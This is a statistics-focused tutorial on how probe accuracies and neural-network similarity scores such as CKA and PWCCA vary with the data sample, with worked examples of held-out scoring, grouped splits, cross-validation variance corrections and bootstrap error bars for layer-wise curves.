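# How probe and similarity-metric results depend on the data sample, and how to measure that dependence

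## What probes and similarity metrics measure, and where the data come in

A neural network passes an input, such as a sentence or an image, through a series of layers to produce an output. Each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations, which researchers treat as the layer's representation of the input. They study these representations with probes and similarity metrics. A probe is a small classifier or regressor trained on the activations, with the network frozen, to predict a property of the input, such as the tense of a sentence. A similarity metric compares two sets of activations, from two layers or two networks, and gives one number for how alike they are. Researchers run both tools on a sample of inputs, and a different sample can give a different result.

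*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) defines a representation as a function that assigns a vector to every input in some domain. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a matrix with one row for each of N given inputs and one column for each of the layer's D neurons. Researchers usually want conclusions about the function, but they compute on the matrix, which holds the function's values only at the N inputs someone chose. Those N inputs are the analysis set, and the full range of inputs they are meant to stand for is the population.

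### Probes and the layer-wise curve

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a model. They fitted a separate linear classifier to the activations at each layer and recorded its error. For ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection, the probe's error on validation images was 0.99 at the raw input, 0.94 after the first block of layers and 0.31 after the sixteenth and last. A plot of such scores against depth is called a layer-wise curve. This one falls throughout, except for a rise from 0.76 to 0.77 between the seventh and eighth blocks. The published table has no error bars, so readers can't tell whether the rise reflects the network or chance variation in the images. A rise of 0.01 matters little, but people also identify peaks and plateaus from curves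 like this.

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, writes a probe's score as PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P), where g is the probe, f the network, D_O the data that trained the network, and D_P the labelled data that train and test the probe. "The accuracy of layer 8" is therefore shorthand for a function of all four. A high score shows that a classifier of this kind can recover the property from the activations, but not that the network uses the property. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Elazar and colleagues erased properties from a language model's representations and found that when probing accuracy for a property was high, erasing it did not necessarily reduce the model's performance much.

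### Similarity metrics

The most common similarity metric for neural networks is probably centered kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, brought into this field. Let X and Y hold the activations of two layers for the same n inputs, one row per input, and subtract from each column its mean. Linear CKA is then

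$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}Y\rVert_F}$$

where the bars with subscript F stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared dot products between every neuron in one layer and every neuron in the other. Kornblith and colleagues point out that the same number comes from a comparison of inputs. Build one n-by-n table of dot products between pairs of inputs for each layer, multiply the two tables entry by entry, and sum. So CKA measures how far two layers agree on which inputs are alike, with no need to pair up neurons. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes it as the cosine of the angle between the two centred tables, running from 0 to 1. Rotating a representation, or multiplying all of it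 by one positive constant, leaves the score alone.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the linear projections of two representations that correlate most strongly, then finds further pairs uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) gives more weight to the projections that account for more of the original activations. Unlike CKA, both methods fit projections to the data before scoring, so they need many inputs. Kornblith and colleagues prove that any score unaffected by invertible linear maps, such as CCA's, is the same for all full-rank representations with at least as many dimensions as there are inputs.

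The neuroscience paper *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) introduced the method of that name (RSA) to avoid having to match a model's units to the channels of a brain recording. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes how the analyst tabulates the distances between the responses to every pair of stimuli for each system, then compares the tables. Analysts often use a rank correlation for this comparison.

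Mutual kNN is more local. For each input i, take its k nearest neighbours in each representation, N_X(i) and N_Y(i), and find the share they have in common:

$$\mathrm{mKNN}(X,Y)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) stresses that mutual kNN depends only on which points are neighbours, so the distances between them need not agree. A score of 0 means no shared neighbours, and 1 means that every neighbourhood matches. The score rises trivially to 1 as k approaches n, the size of the whole set, as *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) illustrates, so readers need both k and n to interpret it.

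### A running example

In this invented example, an analyst has a text encoder with 12 layers of 768 neurons each, the size of BERT base, one of the models in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021). She wrote 200 templates, which are sentences with gaps in them, and filled each in ten ways to make 2,000 sentences, each labeled as past or present tense. She trains one linear probe per layer on the 1,000 sentences from 100 of the templates and tests it on the 1,000 from the other 100. This gives her a layer-wise curve of 12 accuracies. She can also compute CKA between any two layers.

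Ten sentences from one template share most of their wording, so the independent unit (the smallest piece of data that can count as a separate draw) is the template. She has 200 templates.

### The target quantity and its estimate

What is the analyst's number an estimate of? Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, give the cleanest answer for similarity scores. They model the inputs as independent draws from a probability distribution P. The score on the draws in hand is an estimate, and the value it approaches as the draws multiply is the target quantity. (They let the neurons be a random sample too, which suits brain recordings. Someone with the whole network on disk can record all 768 neurons and has only the inputs to worry about.)

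Call the target θ and the estimate θ̂, and write E for an average over all the analysis sets of a given size that one could have drawn. The expected squared error then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\theta-\hat\theta)^2\big]=\big(\theta-\mathbb{E}[\hat\theta]\big)^2+\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat\theta-\mathbb{E}[\hat\theta])^2\big]$$

The first part is the square of the bias, the distance between the target and the average estimate. The second is the variance, the scatter of the estimates around their own average. CKA computed on just two inputs illustrates the difference. After centring, each representation consists of two points on opposite sides of zero, so the score is exactly 1 for any two networks that represent the two inputs differently. Since every such pair of inputs gives the same score, the variance is zero, but the score doesn't indicate how similar the networks are. Repeating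 an analysis on fresh samples of the same size reveals the variance but not the bias, which is the same in every repetition.

Larger samples shrink both, but slowly. Kornblith and colleagues cite a proof that the usual estimate of CKA's numerator (up to a scaling factor) converges to its population value at a rate of 1/√n, so halving the error takes about four times as many inputs. Xiong and colleagues show that CKA has no unbiased estimator, so changing the formula cannot remove the bias entirely.

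An analyst using a probe must first decide which quantity to estimate. It could be the accuracy that this particular probe, trained on these 1,000 sentences, would reach on the whole population. It could also be the average accuracy of all the probes one might have trained on 1,000 sentences from 100 templates, or the accuracy of the best possible linear classifier, which only unlimited training data would find. *On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) bases its method on the gap between the best classifier for the data in hand and the best one overall. Test scores are direct evidence only about the probes the analyst trained, but a claim that layer 8 represents tense better than layer 5 seems to be about the best classifiers.

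### Four ways in for the data, and one for chance

The data affect a result first through the items used to train the probe or fit the projection. With a different hundred templates in the training half, the analyst would get different weights at every layer and different accuracies on the same test sentences. A flexible probe can also memorise its training items. Hewitt and Liang, whose work Belinkov reviews, measured this by assigning labels at random and testing how well a probe could still predict them. CKA, RSA and mutual kNN have no fitting step, so this source of variation doesn't affect them. CCA does fit projections, and ordinarily scores them on the same inputs, so held-out scoring matters for CCA as well as for probes.

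Results also depend on the items used for scoring. Even when the probe is fixed, its accuracy is an average over 1,000 particular sentences, some easy and some hard. A similarity metric without a fitting step uses no other data.

The number of items affects results separately from which items are used. Zhu and colleagues surveyed common probing suites and found datasets ranging from hundreds of items to more than 100,000. Extra training items bring a probe closer to the best classifier of its kind, while extra test items make it easier to tell two probes apart, so a single figure for "dataset size" combines two numbers with different effects. The number of inputs also changes the expected similarity score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) gives the average mutual kNN score for two unrelated representations as k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbors and n is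 the number of inputs. With k = 10, that is about 0.10 for 100 inputs and 0.01 for 1,000.

Results also depend on the population that the items represent. Belinkov observes that researchers define a probing task in the abstract but carry it out on a finite dataset, and that hardly anyone had studied how the size and composition of that dataset affect results. Similarity studies have the same gap between the general claim and the data used to test it. Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models on Places-365, a collection of scene photographs, and compared language models with vision models on captioned images from Wikipedia. From these and other findings, they argued that networks in general are converging on a shared representation of reality. *Back into Plato's Cave* objects that later papers usually cite this broad hypothesis without the narrower experimental conditions that supported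 it. The objection seems fair, and it applies to many other hypotheses too.

Random seeds add variation unrelated to the data. One seed sets the network's starting weights, and another may set the probe's. Fitting a linear probe is a convex problem, as Alain and Bengio note, so training can't get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum, and two fully fitted probes reach the same training loss whatever their seeds. This isn't guaranteed for probes with hidden layers. The effect of the network's seed depends on the measure used. Ding and colleagues compared ten BERT base models that differed only in pretraining seed, and found that probing accuracy depended strongly on the layer and weakly on the seed, while PWCCA distance depended mainly on the seed. Under PWCCA, layer 7 of one network was further from layer 7 of a network with a different seed than from any other layer of its own network.

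If a script uses one seed both to initialise the probe and to pick the training sentences, the spread across seeds combines variation from initialisation with variation from the data sample. Zhu and colleagues separated the two by running five seeds on each fixed subset of the data.

### Sampling error and dataset shift

Variation between samples drawn from one population is sampling error, which bootstrapping, subsampling and confidence intervals measure. For example, *Statistical inference on representational geometries* treats experimental conditions as random draws from a population, so that RSA conclusions extend to that population. Dataset shift is a change in the population itself. Zhu and colleagues similarly distinguish reliability (whether a test gives the same result when repeated) from robustness (whether the result carries over from the experimental setting to the real world).

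A toy calculation shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose two encoders have only two neurons each. In both, the first neuron records sentence length. The second neuron records something peculiar to that encoder, unrelated to length or to anything in the other encoder, and has variance 1. If the length neuron has variance v, the formula for linear CKA gives a target quantity of

$$\frac{v^2}{v^2+1}$$

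For a population of sentences whose lengths vary widely, say v = 9, the target is 81/82, or about 0.99. With 2,000 independent sentences and normally distributed activations, the estimate would fall within about 0.002 of that value 95% of the time. The analyst would correctly report that the two encoders are nearly identical on that population, with a tiny error bar.

Now take a second collection in which sentence lengths have a third of the spread, so that v = 1 and the target is 0.5. The encoders are the same, and the first interval was computed correctly. It described the scatter of estimates around 0.99, and more data from the first collection would not have moved it towards 0.5. If the analyst had suspected that length was behind the agreement, she could have scored only sentences of similar length from her first collection and seen a lower score, but the interval gave her no reason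 to try this.

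## Splitting the data and scoring learned projections on held-out items

Probes and CCA both find the weights that work best on a set of items. If the analyst scores those weights on the same items, the score includes every chance pattern that the fit picked up. A layer has hundreds of neurons, and with that many weights to adjust, chance patterns can account for most of the score.

### How much of a score can be chance

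Take the analyst's 1,000 training sentences and one layer of 768 neurons. Suppose she draws a random number for each sentence and fits an ordinary least-squares regression that predicts these numbers from the activations. There is nothing to find. Yet R-squared, the share of the numbers' variance that the regression accounts for, has a high expected value on those same sentences:

$$\mathbb{E}[R^2]=\frac{p}{n-1}=\frac{768}{999}\approx 0.77$$

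Here p is the number of features and n the number of items. Once she has subtracted their mean, the 1,000 random numbers form a vector that can point in any direction in a 999-dimensional space. The features span 768 of those dimensions, so on average 768/999 of the vector's squared length lies within their span. That fraction is R-squared, and the correlation between the predicted and actual numbers is its square root, which is near 0.88.

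On new sentences, the correlation averages zero. R-squared falls well below zero, to about −3.3 if the activations are normally distributed, because the predictions are noise and do worse than always guessing the mean.

Classifiers have the same problem. If 1,000 points in 768 dimensions have no special alignment, a flat boundary can separate them under almost any random assignment of two labels. Without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), the analyst's tense probe could reach 100% training accuracy on labels she got by flipping a coin.

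Chance also flattens the differences between layers. If the best possible regression on a layer accounts for a share ρ² of a variable's variance, the in-sample figure is about

$$\rho^2+(1-\rho^2)\,\frac{p}{n-1}$$

This formula gives 0.86 for a layer whose true share is 0.40 and 0.88 for a layer whose true share is 0.50. The gap shrinks from 0.10 to about 0.02, so a reader of the layer-wise curve could easily conclude that the two layers have the same share.

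### The same problem in CCA

CCA between a layer and a single variable is this regression, so it gives the same 0.88 for a variable with no relation to the layer. With many variables in place of one, CCA can adjust both projections, so the top correlations rise further.

Suppose she compares two unrelated layers of 768 neurons on 1,000 sentences. Each layer spans 768 of the 999 available dimensions, so the two spans must overlap in at least 768 + 768 − 999 = 537 dimensions. Within that overlap, CCA can match projections of the two layers perfectly, so 537 of the 768 correlations equal 1, and the average squared correlation over all 768 is again 0.77. The reweighting in PWCCA doesn't fix this, since most of the correlations it averages are already 1. With 768 sentences or fewer, all of them are 1, in line with the proof by Kornblith and colleagues.

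In held-out CCA, the analyst learns the pairs of projections on training items only. She then applies these fixed projections to the test items, correlates the two sets of projected values for each pair, and averages the correlations. She should also use the training items to compute PWCCA's weights and the column means she subtracts. For unrelated layers, the test correlations scatter around zero.

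She'll usually want to regularise here too. Directions in which the activations barely vary are often mostly noise, but CCA divides out the variance in each direction, so they can count as much as any other. Adding a small constant to the diagonal of each layer's covariance matrix limits their influence.

Held-out scores err in the other direction. Projections learned from 1,000 sentences are worse than the best possible ones, so their held-out score tends to understate what the best ones could do. In the regression case, the population value lies, on average, between the held-out R-squared and the in-sample one, so it is useful to report both. For the random numbers above, the two values are −3.3 and 0.77, and a gap that wide is a clear sign that she needs regularisation or more data.

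### The procedure in order

1. Name the independent unit. In the tense example it is the template.
2. Assign whole units at random to three parts. The analyst might put 100 templates in a fitting part, 60 in a validation part and 40 in a test part, which gives 1,000, 600 and 400 sentences.
3. Fit the probe or projection on the fitting part. This includes any centring, rescaling or reduction to principal components, since each of these also learns something from the data.
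4. Choose the strength of regularisation on the validation part. If the analyst intends to single out one layer, she chooses it here as well.
5. Score on the test part, and change nothing afterwards.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with new random assignments, and report the scores from all of them.

Picking the best layer from a curve is a choice among 12 candidates, but people skip step 4 for layers more often than for regularisation, probably because reading the peak off a curve doesn't feel like fitting. Suppose all 12 layers have a true accuracy of 0.80, and each test accuracy has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest of the 12 test accuracies would then average about 0.83, which is 0.03 too high. In practice the layers share test sentences, so their errors are correlated and the excess is smaller.

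If the analyst only wants to show the curve, she can score every layer on the test part. If she wants to state the accuracy of the best layer, she should use the 60 validation templates to pick the layer and the other 40 to measure its accuracy. She may also pick different layers across repeats, say 8, 7, 8, 10 and 8. These choices are worth reporting because they show how uncertain the peak's location is.

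### Which unit counts as independent

The right unit depends on the claim. One way to choose it is to ask what would be new if someone collected the data again. For example, a second analyst studying tense would write new templates, not just new sentences from the old ones.

The number of items can far exceed the number of units. In *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model*, Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021) tested whether a speech model's representations could be used to tell if two recordings contained the same word. Their 2.9 million pairs came from 2,400 recordings of 300 words, so each recording appeared in about 2,400 pairs.

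An item can belong to two kinds of unit. A recording of a spoken word, for example, belongs to both a speaker and a word. If a claim concerns new speakers saying new words, the analyst has to hold out both. If she reserves 20% of speakers and 20% of words, and the recordings are spread evenly, 64% of them are available for training and 4% for testing. She has to discard the other 32%, which pair a reserved speaker with a training word or the reverse. Many analysts will hold out only one kind of unit to avoid losing that much data, in which case they should limit the claim to new units of that kind.

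### Recordings and distinct words in speech research

Pasad and colleagues' work on speech models shows both the move to held-out scoring and the difficulty of choosing the unit. Their 2021 paper studied wav2vec 2.0, a model trained on unlabelled audio. They preferred tools such as PWCCA over probes, partly because it is unclear how design decisions affect a classifier's results. To look for word meaning, they compared each layer's vectors for spoken words with GloVe embeddings, word vectors learned from text.

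This comparison used about 4,800 recordings covering 2,700 distinct words. The paper describes separate training and development data for mutual information, another of its measures, but only a single set for CCA. The smaller version of the model has 768 dimensions per layer. If the 4,800 recordings were independent, the average squared correlation for unrelated vectors would be 768/4,799, or 0.16, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.40.

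Pasad and colleagues repeated each experiment on four sample sets and found that CCA scores typically varied by less than 0.02. This is good evidence that the scores are stable, but it isn't evidence against overfitting, because the four sets were about the same size and so chance raised the scores on each by about the same amount. Their finding that similarity to GloVe peaks at layers 7 and 8 of the smaller model may well still be right, since chance doesn't raise the score of one layer more than that of another of the same width. The heights of the curve and the sizes of the gaps between layers are harder to trust.

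In 2024 the group changed the protocol. *What Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Know About Words?*, by Pasad, Chien and colleagues, compared ten speech models and ran each PWCCA experiment with five train-validation-test splits to avoid overfitting. The plots show the mean of the five runs with a shaded band from the minimum to the maximum, and in most plots the band is too thin to see.

They also had far more data: 364,000 recordings from LibriSpeech, a corpus of read speech. If the recordings were independent, the chance value of the average squared correlation would be only 0.002. But they cover only 9,900 distinct words, an average of 37 recordings per word, and the properties under study belong to words. Every recording of "light", for instance, has the same syntactic vector, which holds the share of the word's uses as a noun (0.52), an adjective (0.41) and so on. About 8,600 words have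 syntactic vectors, and about 4,000 have semantic ones.

Pasad and colleagues don't specify whether all recordings of a word go to the same side of a split. This matters because, if they split by recording, nearly every test word also occurs in training. A projection could then score well by identifying the word and returning the vector it learned for that word, without any general representation of syntax or meaning.

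An extreme case shows how much this could matter. Suppose all recordings of a word produced identical activations and every word had the same number of recordings. Each test recording would duplicate a training recording, so the held-out score would equal the in-sample score on words. For vectors with no relation to a 768-dimensional layer, the average squared correlation would be 0.19 with 4,000 words (768/3,999) and 0.09 with 8,600, corresponding to correlations of 0.44 and 0.30. Real recordings of a word differ by speaker and context, which lowers these figures, while uneven numbers of recordings per word raise them. Anyone who reuses the published code should check how it splits the data before drawing strong conclusions from the height of a curve.

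The same paper also includes a measurement that can't be split by word. To measure word identity, Pasad and colleagues took about 7,000 recordings of 500 words and represented each word by a vector with a 1 in its own position and 0 elsewhere. No projection can learn the position of a word that is missing from training, so every word has to appear in both the training and held-out sets. Since the claim is about new recordings of familiar words, it is natural to hold out speakers instead.

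The shaded band shows that it made little difference which recordings went into which part of the split. All five results come from dividing the same 9,900 words, so the band doesn't show how far the curve would move with another 9,900 words, or with speech other than LibriSpeech (the group compared speech domains separately, on other tasks). If the results had come from five fresh samples of speech, the band would contain the median of all possible results about 94% of the time. It would miss only when all five results fell on the same side of the median, which has a probability of 2/32.

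### Repeated splits are not fresh samples

The same objection applies to k-fold cross-validation, in which the analyst splits the data into k parts, or folds, and tests on each in turn after training on the rest. With five folds, any two training sets share three quarters of their items, and every item appears in one test set and four training sets. The five scores therefore aren't independent, and dividing their standard deviation by the square root of 5 usually gives too small a standard error.

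No formula can fix this for every dataset. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no estimator of the variance of a k-fold score is unbiased under all distributions. The core of the difficulty takes only a little algebra. Let each test error have mean μ and variance σ². Two errors in the same fold have covariance ω, since they come from the same trained probe. Two errors in different folds have covariance γ, since their training sets overlap. With n items in folds of m, the variance of the average error is

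$$\frac{1}{n}\,\sigma^2+\frac{m-1}{n}\,\omega+\frac{n-m}{n}\,\gamma$$

To estimate σ², ω and γ, the analyst can average squares and products of the observed errors. But the expected value is σ² + μ² for a squared error, ω + μ² for a product within a fold, and γ + μ² for a product across folds. Because the three coefficients in the formula add up to 1, any combination that weights σ², ω and γ correctly also adds μ² to the result. She would have to subtract μ², which she doesn't know. She could estimate it with the square of the average error, but that is too large on average by exactly the variance she is trying to find.

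In an earlier version of the paper, Bengio and Grandvalet (2003) warned that naive estimators may grossly underestimate the variance and confirmed this in numerical experiments.

A rough correction is still much better than none, and the most convenient one comes from Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*. They considered J random splits, each with n₁ training items and n₂ test items. If the J scores have variance s² around their mean, the naive variance of the mean is s²/J. Their corrected version is

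$$\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{n_2}{n_1}\right)s^2$$

For five random 80/20 splits, the bracket is 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.45, where the naive formula has 0.20. The corrected standard error is therefore √(0.45/0.20) = 1.5 times the naive one. With 100 splits it would be about five times as large. Adding splits drives the naive standard error towards zero, even though the analyst can't learn about new templates by reshuffling the old ones. The corrected standard error never falls below half the standard deviation of the scores.

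The extra term accounts for the correlation between splits. If any two scores have correlation r, their spread around their own mean reflects only the variation they don't share. The shared part shifts all the scores together, so it doesn't show up in that spread, and the analyst has to add it back as r/(1 − r) times s². Nadeau and Bengio couldn't estimate r directly, so they approximated it by treating the error on a test item as if it depended on the item and the size of the training set, but not on which items were in the training set. Then r is the fraction of the data in each test set, n₂/(n₁ + n₂), and r/(1 − r) becomes n₂/n₁.

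This approximation seems reasonable for a well-regularised linear probe, whose predictions change little from one training set to the next. If a probe's predictions change a lot, the true r may be higher or lower than assumed, which would make the correction inaccurate.

Suppose the analyst's five splits give layer 8 accuracies of 0.86, 0.88, 0.85, 0.89 and 0.87 (invented numbers). The mean is 0.87 and the standard deviation is 0.016. The naive standard error is 0.007 and the corrected one is 0.011. With only five scores, a 95% interval extends 2.78 corrected standard errors each way, from about 0.84 to 0.90. Her validation templates count towards n₁ because r depends on each test set's share of all templates, which is 40 out of 200. The formula also assumes independent items, so it applies only if she splits by template.

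Nadeau and Bengio tested the correction by simulation. They drew 500 samples of 300 examples each from a letter-recognition dataset of 20,000, and ran significance tests that should have rejected a true null hypothesis 10% of the time. The uncorrected test on repeated splits rejected it far more often, at a rate they called "ridiculously high". With 90/10 splits, the corrected test rejected it at about the intended rate or slightly less often. Using more than 15 splits did little to improve the corrected test's ability to detect real differences.

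They also proposed a slower method that doesn't need the approximation for r. The analyst randomly divides the templates into two halves of 100 and runs the whole procedure on each. Because the halves share no templates, half the squared difference between their scores is an unbiased estimate of the variance at that smaller size. She averages this estimate over five to ten random divisions. The result tends to be too large for the full dataset, since smaller training sets usually give more variable probes, but an analyst making a strong claim may prefer to overestimate the variance. A cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole templates with replacement, can also estimate this variation.

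Nadeau and Bengio make explicit that all of these methods concern the average accuracy of probes trained on samples of a given size, not the accuracy of one particular probe. An analyst who plans to keep and use a single probe needs a test set that played no part in training it.

### Related items on both sides of a split

Splitting by sentence instead of by template leaks information from training to test. If an analyst puts a random half of the 2,000 sentences into training, each test sentence shares its template with nine others, and the chance that none of them is in training is about 1 in 500. If each template also fixes the tense, a linear probe with 768 neurons and only 200 templates has more than enough weights to memorise a label for every template. Even if the analyst had assigned the labels to templates at random, the probe could do well on the test sentences, though it would score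 50% on new templates.

Leakage raises the score by varying amounts, and the only way to find out how much is to run both kinds of split. Jia and Mu (2026) did so in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, a study of chain-of-thought, the reasoning a language model writes before its answer. They altered one step in a correct chain, removed everything after it and had the model continue. The model might ignore the error, correct it, or follow it to a wrong answer. They then trained probes on the hidden states of Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open language model, to predict which of these would happen.

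One question could yield up to 15 continuations, so random folds would put continuations of the same question in both the training and test sets. Jia and Mu kept all continuations of a question in one fold. Accuracy differed from that with random folds by less than two percentage points on every task.

Their probes had less room to memorise than the analyst's. Jia and Mu reduced 10,752 features to 128 principal components and used 2,000 examples, so the chance value of R-squared would be about 0.06 for independent items. Different continuations of a question could also have different outcomes, in which case recognising the question would not be enough to predict the outcome. Neither limit on memorisation applies to a 768-feature probe with a label that is constant within each template, so the small gap they found doesn't justify skipping grouping elsewhere.

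Jia and Mu take the result as confirmation that the probes detect behaviour and not artefacts of particular questions. That seems fair for individual questions, but grouping by question still leaves questions from the same benchmark on both sides of the split. The model followed the error in 3.9% of continuations on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, and in 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. On data that mix the two, a probe that only detected which benchmark a question came from would predict better than chance. Testing for this requires holding out whole benchmarks, and there are very few of them to split.

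A far larger error in the same study came from the labels, not the folds. Jia and Mu first labelled the outcomes with a keyword rule, and their probes reached 99.9% accuracy on the three-way classification. The rule sometimes counted words in the altered step as the model's own correction, so the labels partly reflected which kind of alteration the researchers had made. When a language model labelled the outcomes instead, the same kind of probe on the same features reached 75.0%. No split would have revealed the problem, because both the training and test data contained the faulty labels.

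### Balanced labels in small sets

Leakage usually makes scores too high, but small balanced datasets can make them too low. The cause is easy to miss because balancing a dataset is normally good practice.

Suppose a dataset has ten true and ten false statements, and a probe learns only which label is more common in its training data. The analyst leaves out one statement at a time and trains on the other 19. When she leaves out a true statement, the training data contain nine true and ten false statements, so the probe predicts "false". When she leaves out a false one, it predicts "true". Its accuracy is 0%. Because the full dataset has equal numbers of each label, a training set with more true statements always leaves a test set with more false ones, and vice versa.

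The effect shrinks with larger sets. With 2,000 independent sentences, 400 of them in the test part, a probe like this would average about 48%. But the size of the effect again depends on the number of units. If the tense analyst has 100 past and 100 present templates, trains on 160 and tests on 40, the average is about 44%.

The effect can also persist in a large dataset when the items fall into small balanced groups. Suppose a dataset has ten statements about each of many countries, five true and five false, and the analyst randomly puts eight of each ten into training. In four cases out of nine, the two test statements for a country have the same label. The training set then has five statements about that country with the opposite label and only three with the same label, so a probe that can recognise only the country gets both test statements wrong. In the other five cases, the training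 set has four of each and the probe gets one of the two right. Its average accuracy is 5/18, or about 28%. Adding more countries doesn't help, because the same imbalance can arise within each one.

An accuracy of 28% on a two-way task looks wrong, so the analyst will probably investigate. If the layer carries some information about truth, the same dependence may lower the accuracy from, say, 75% to 70%, which is easy to miss. She can prevent this by putting four true and four false statements about every country into training, so that the country doesn't predict the label. Balancing the labels only across the whole dataset would leave the imbalance within countries. Holding out entire countries also works, provided that each part of the split has equal numbers of true and false statements, and it tests whether the probe works on countries it wasn't trained on.

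## Putting error bars on a layer-wise probing curve

Suppose that in the tense example, with 100 templates for training and 100 for testing, the probe on layer 7 classifies 80% of the 1,000 test sentences correctly and the probe on layer 9 classifies 82% correctly. The analyst can't tell from the curve alone whether layer 9 is really better, because other templates would have given different percentages.

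Writing more templates takes time, but she can use the ones she has to simulate drawing new samples. In a bootstrap, she draws a new sample of the same size from her data, with replacement, so some templates appear several times and others not at all. She recomputes the result on many such resamples, and the spread of these results estimates how much the result would vary between real samples. What she resamples determines which sources of variation the spread includes.

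### Test items, training items and seeds

To measure how much the scores depend on the test items, she keeps the probes fixed.

1. Train one probe per layer and record whether it gets each test sentence right. This gives a table with 1,000 rows and 12 columns.
2. Draw 100 test templates with replacement, taking all ten sentences of a template each time it comes up.
3. Compute the accuracy of all 12 layers on that draw.
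4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. For each layer, take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the accuracies as a 95% interval.

This takes seconds because she never retrains a probe. The interval is for the accuracy these 12 probes would reach on the whole population of templates. It doesn't include how much the probes would vary with different training data, and she has to refit them to measure that.

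1. Keep the test set fixed.
2. Draw 100 training templates with replacement, again with all their sentences.
3. Refit everything at every layer, including the centring and the choice of regularisation.
4. Score the new probes on the original test sentences.
5. Repeat perhaps 200 times and take the standard deviation of each layer's accuracies.

The standard deviation of these accuracies is more useful than their mean, because probes trained on a resample tend to score lower than probes trained on all 100 templates. Each template has a 37% chance of being left out of a resample, so a resample contains only about 63 distinct templates.

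The last procedure varies only the seed.

1. Keep the training and test sets fixed.
2. Refit each probe with a new seed, which changes its starting weights and the order in which it sees the data.
3. Score it, repeat ten or twenty times, and take the standard deviation.

For a fully fitted linear probe, the variation between training runs on the same data should be close to zero, because the fitting problem is convex. Low variation means that the optimiser is reliable, but it doesn't measure how much the result depends on the data sample.

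*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) compares these sources of variance for whole networks. In its experiments, models trained on bootstrap resamples were scored on the items left out. Data sampling was the largest source of variance, and the variance from initialisation was generally less than half as large. The limited size of the test sets seemed to explain the data-sampling variance well. Resampling the test items is therefore probably the best choice for an analyst with time for only one procedure, particularly if her probes are linear.

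The meaning of a published error bar depends on what the seed controlled. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) tested six models of EEG (electrical recordings of brain activity) on nine tasks. On four tasks, each seed drew a new split of the people in the dataset, while the other five used a fixed split. With a fixed split, a probe on a pretrained model gives the same score every time, so they reported that score without an error bar rather than with one of zero width. One of the fixed test sets contains recordings from only four people, and changing the seed can't show how the result would differ for other people.

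### Comparing layers 7 and 9

If the analyst treats the two accuracies as separate measurements on independent sentences, the standard error of their difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.80\times0.20}{1000}+\frac{0.82\times0.18}{1000}}=0.0175$$

and a 95% interval for layer 9's lead runs from −1.4 to 5.4 percentage points. This formula would be right if she had tested the two layers on different sentences. She tested them on the same ones, and they mostly succeed and fail together. Both layers are right on 770 sentences and both are wrong on 150. Only layer 7 is right on 30 (3%), and only layer 9 is right on 50 (5%).

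So she should work with the difference for each sentence. Let d be 1 if only layer 9 is right, −1 if only layer 7 is right, and 0 otherwise. Its mean is 0.02 and its variance is 0.08 − 0.02² = 0.0796, so the paired standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0796}{1000}}=0.0089$$

The interval now runs from about 0.3 to 3.7 points and excludes zero. Pairing removes the variation that the layers share. In general,

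$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B)=\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

and here the covariance term cancels about three quarters of the variance.

Every layer must use the same resample so that the bootstrap preserves the covariance between layers' scores. The analyst draws one list of template numbers and applies it to all 12 columns of her table. If she drew a new list for each layer, an unusually hard draw might lower layer 7's score without affecting layer 9's, and the covariance would be lost. The bootstrap would then overstate the spread of the difference between two layers' scores, and the best layer would seem less stable than it is. Training resamples should also give every layer the same training templates.

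### Ten sentences from one template

The paired calculation still treats 1,000 sentences as 1,000 independent draws. Suppose that, for two sentences from the same template, the values of d have a correlation of ρ = 0.3. With m = 10 sentences per template, the variance of the average grows by the factor

$$1+(m-1)\rho=1+9\times0.3=3.7$$

which statisticians call the design effect. The standard error grows by the square root of 3.7, from 0.0089 to 0.0172. The interval for layer 9's lead becomes −1.4 to 5.4 points, so the analyst can no longer distinguish it from zero. Her 1,000 sentences are worth about 270 independent ones for this comparison. She can't conclude that the layers are equal either, since the interval also allows a lead of five points. The number of templates needed to settle the matter is a question for power analysis.

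The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption about the *differences*. A correlation measured on one layer's errors may be far from the one she needs. For example, a template with a rare verb may be so hard that the probes on both layers get all ten sentences wrong. This raises the within-template correlation of each layer's errors, but every d for that template is zero. The conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure, because with ten sentences per template, a correlation of only 0.034 between the differences brings zero into the interval.

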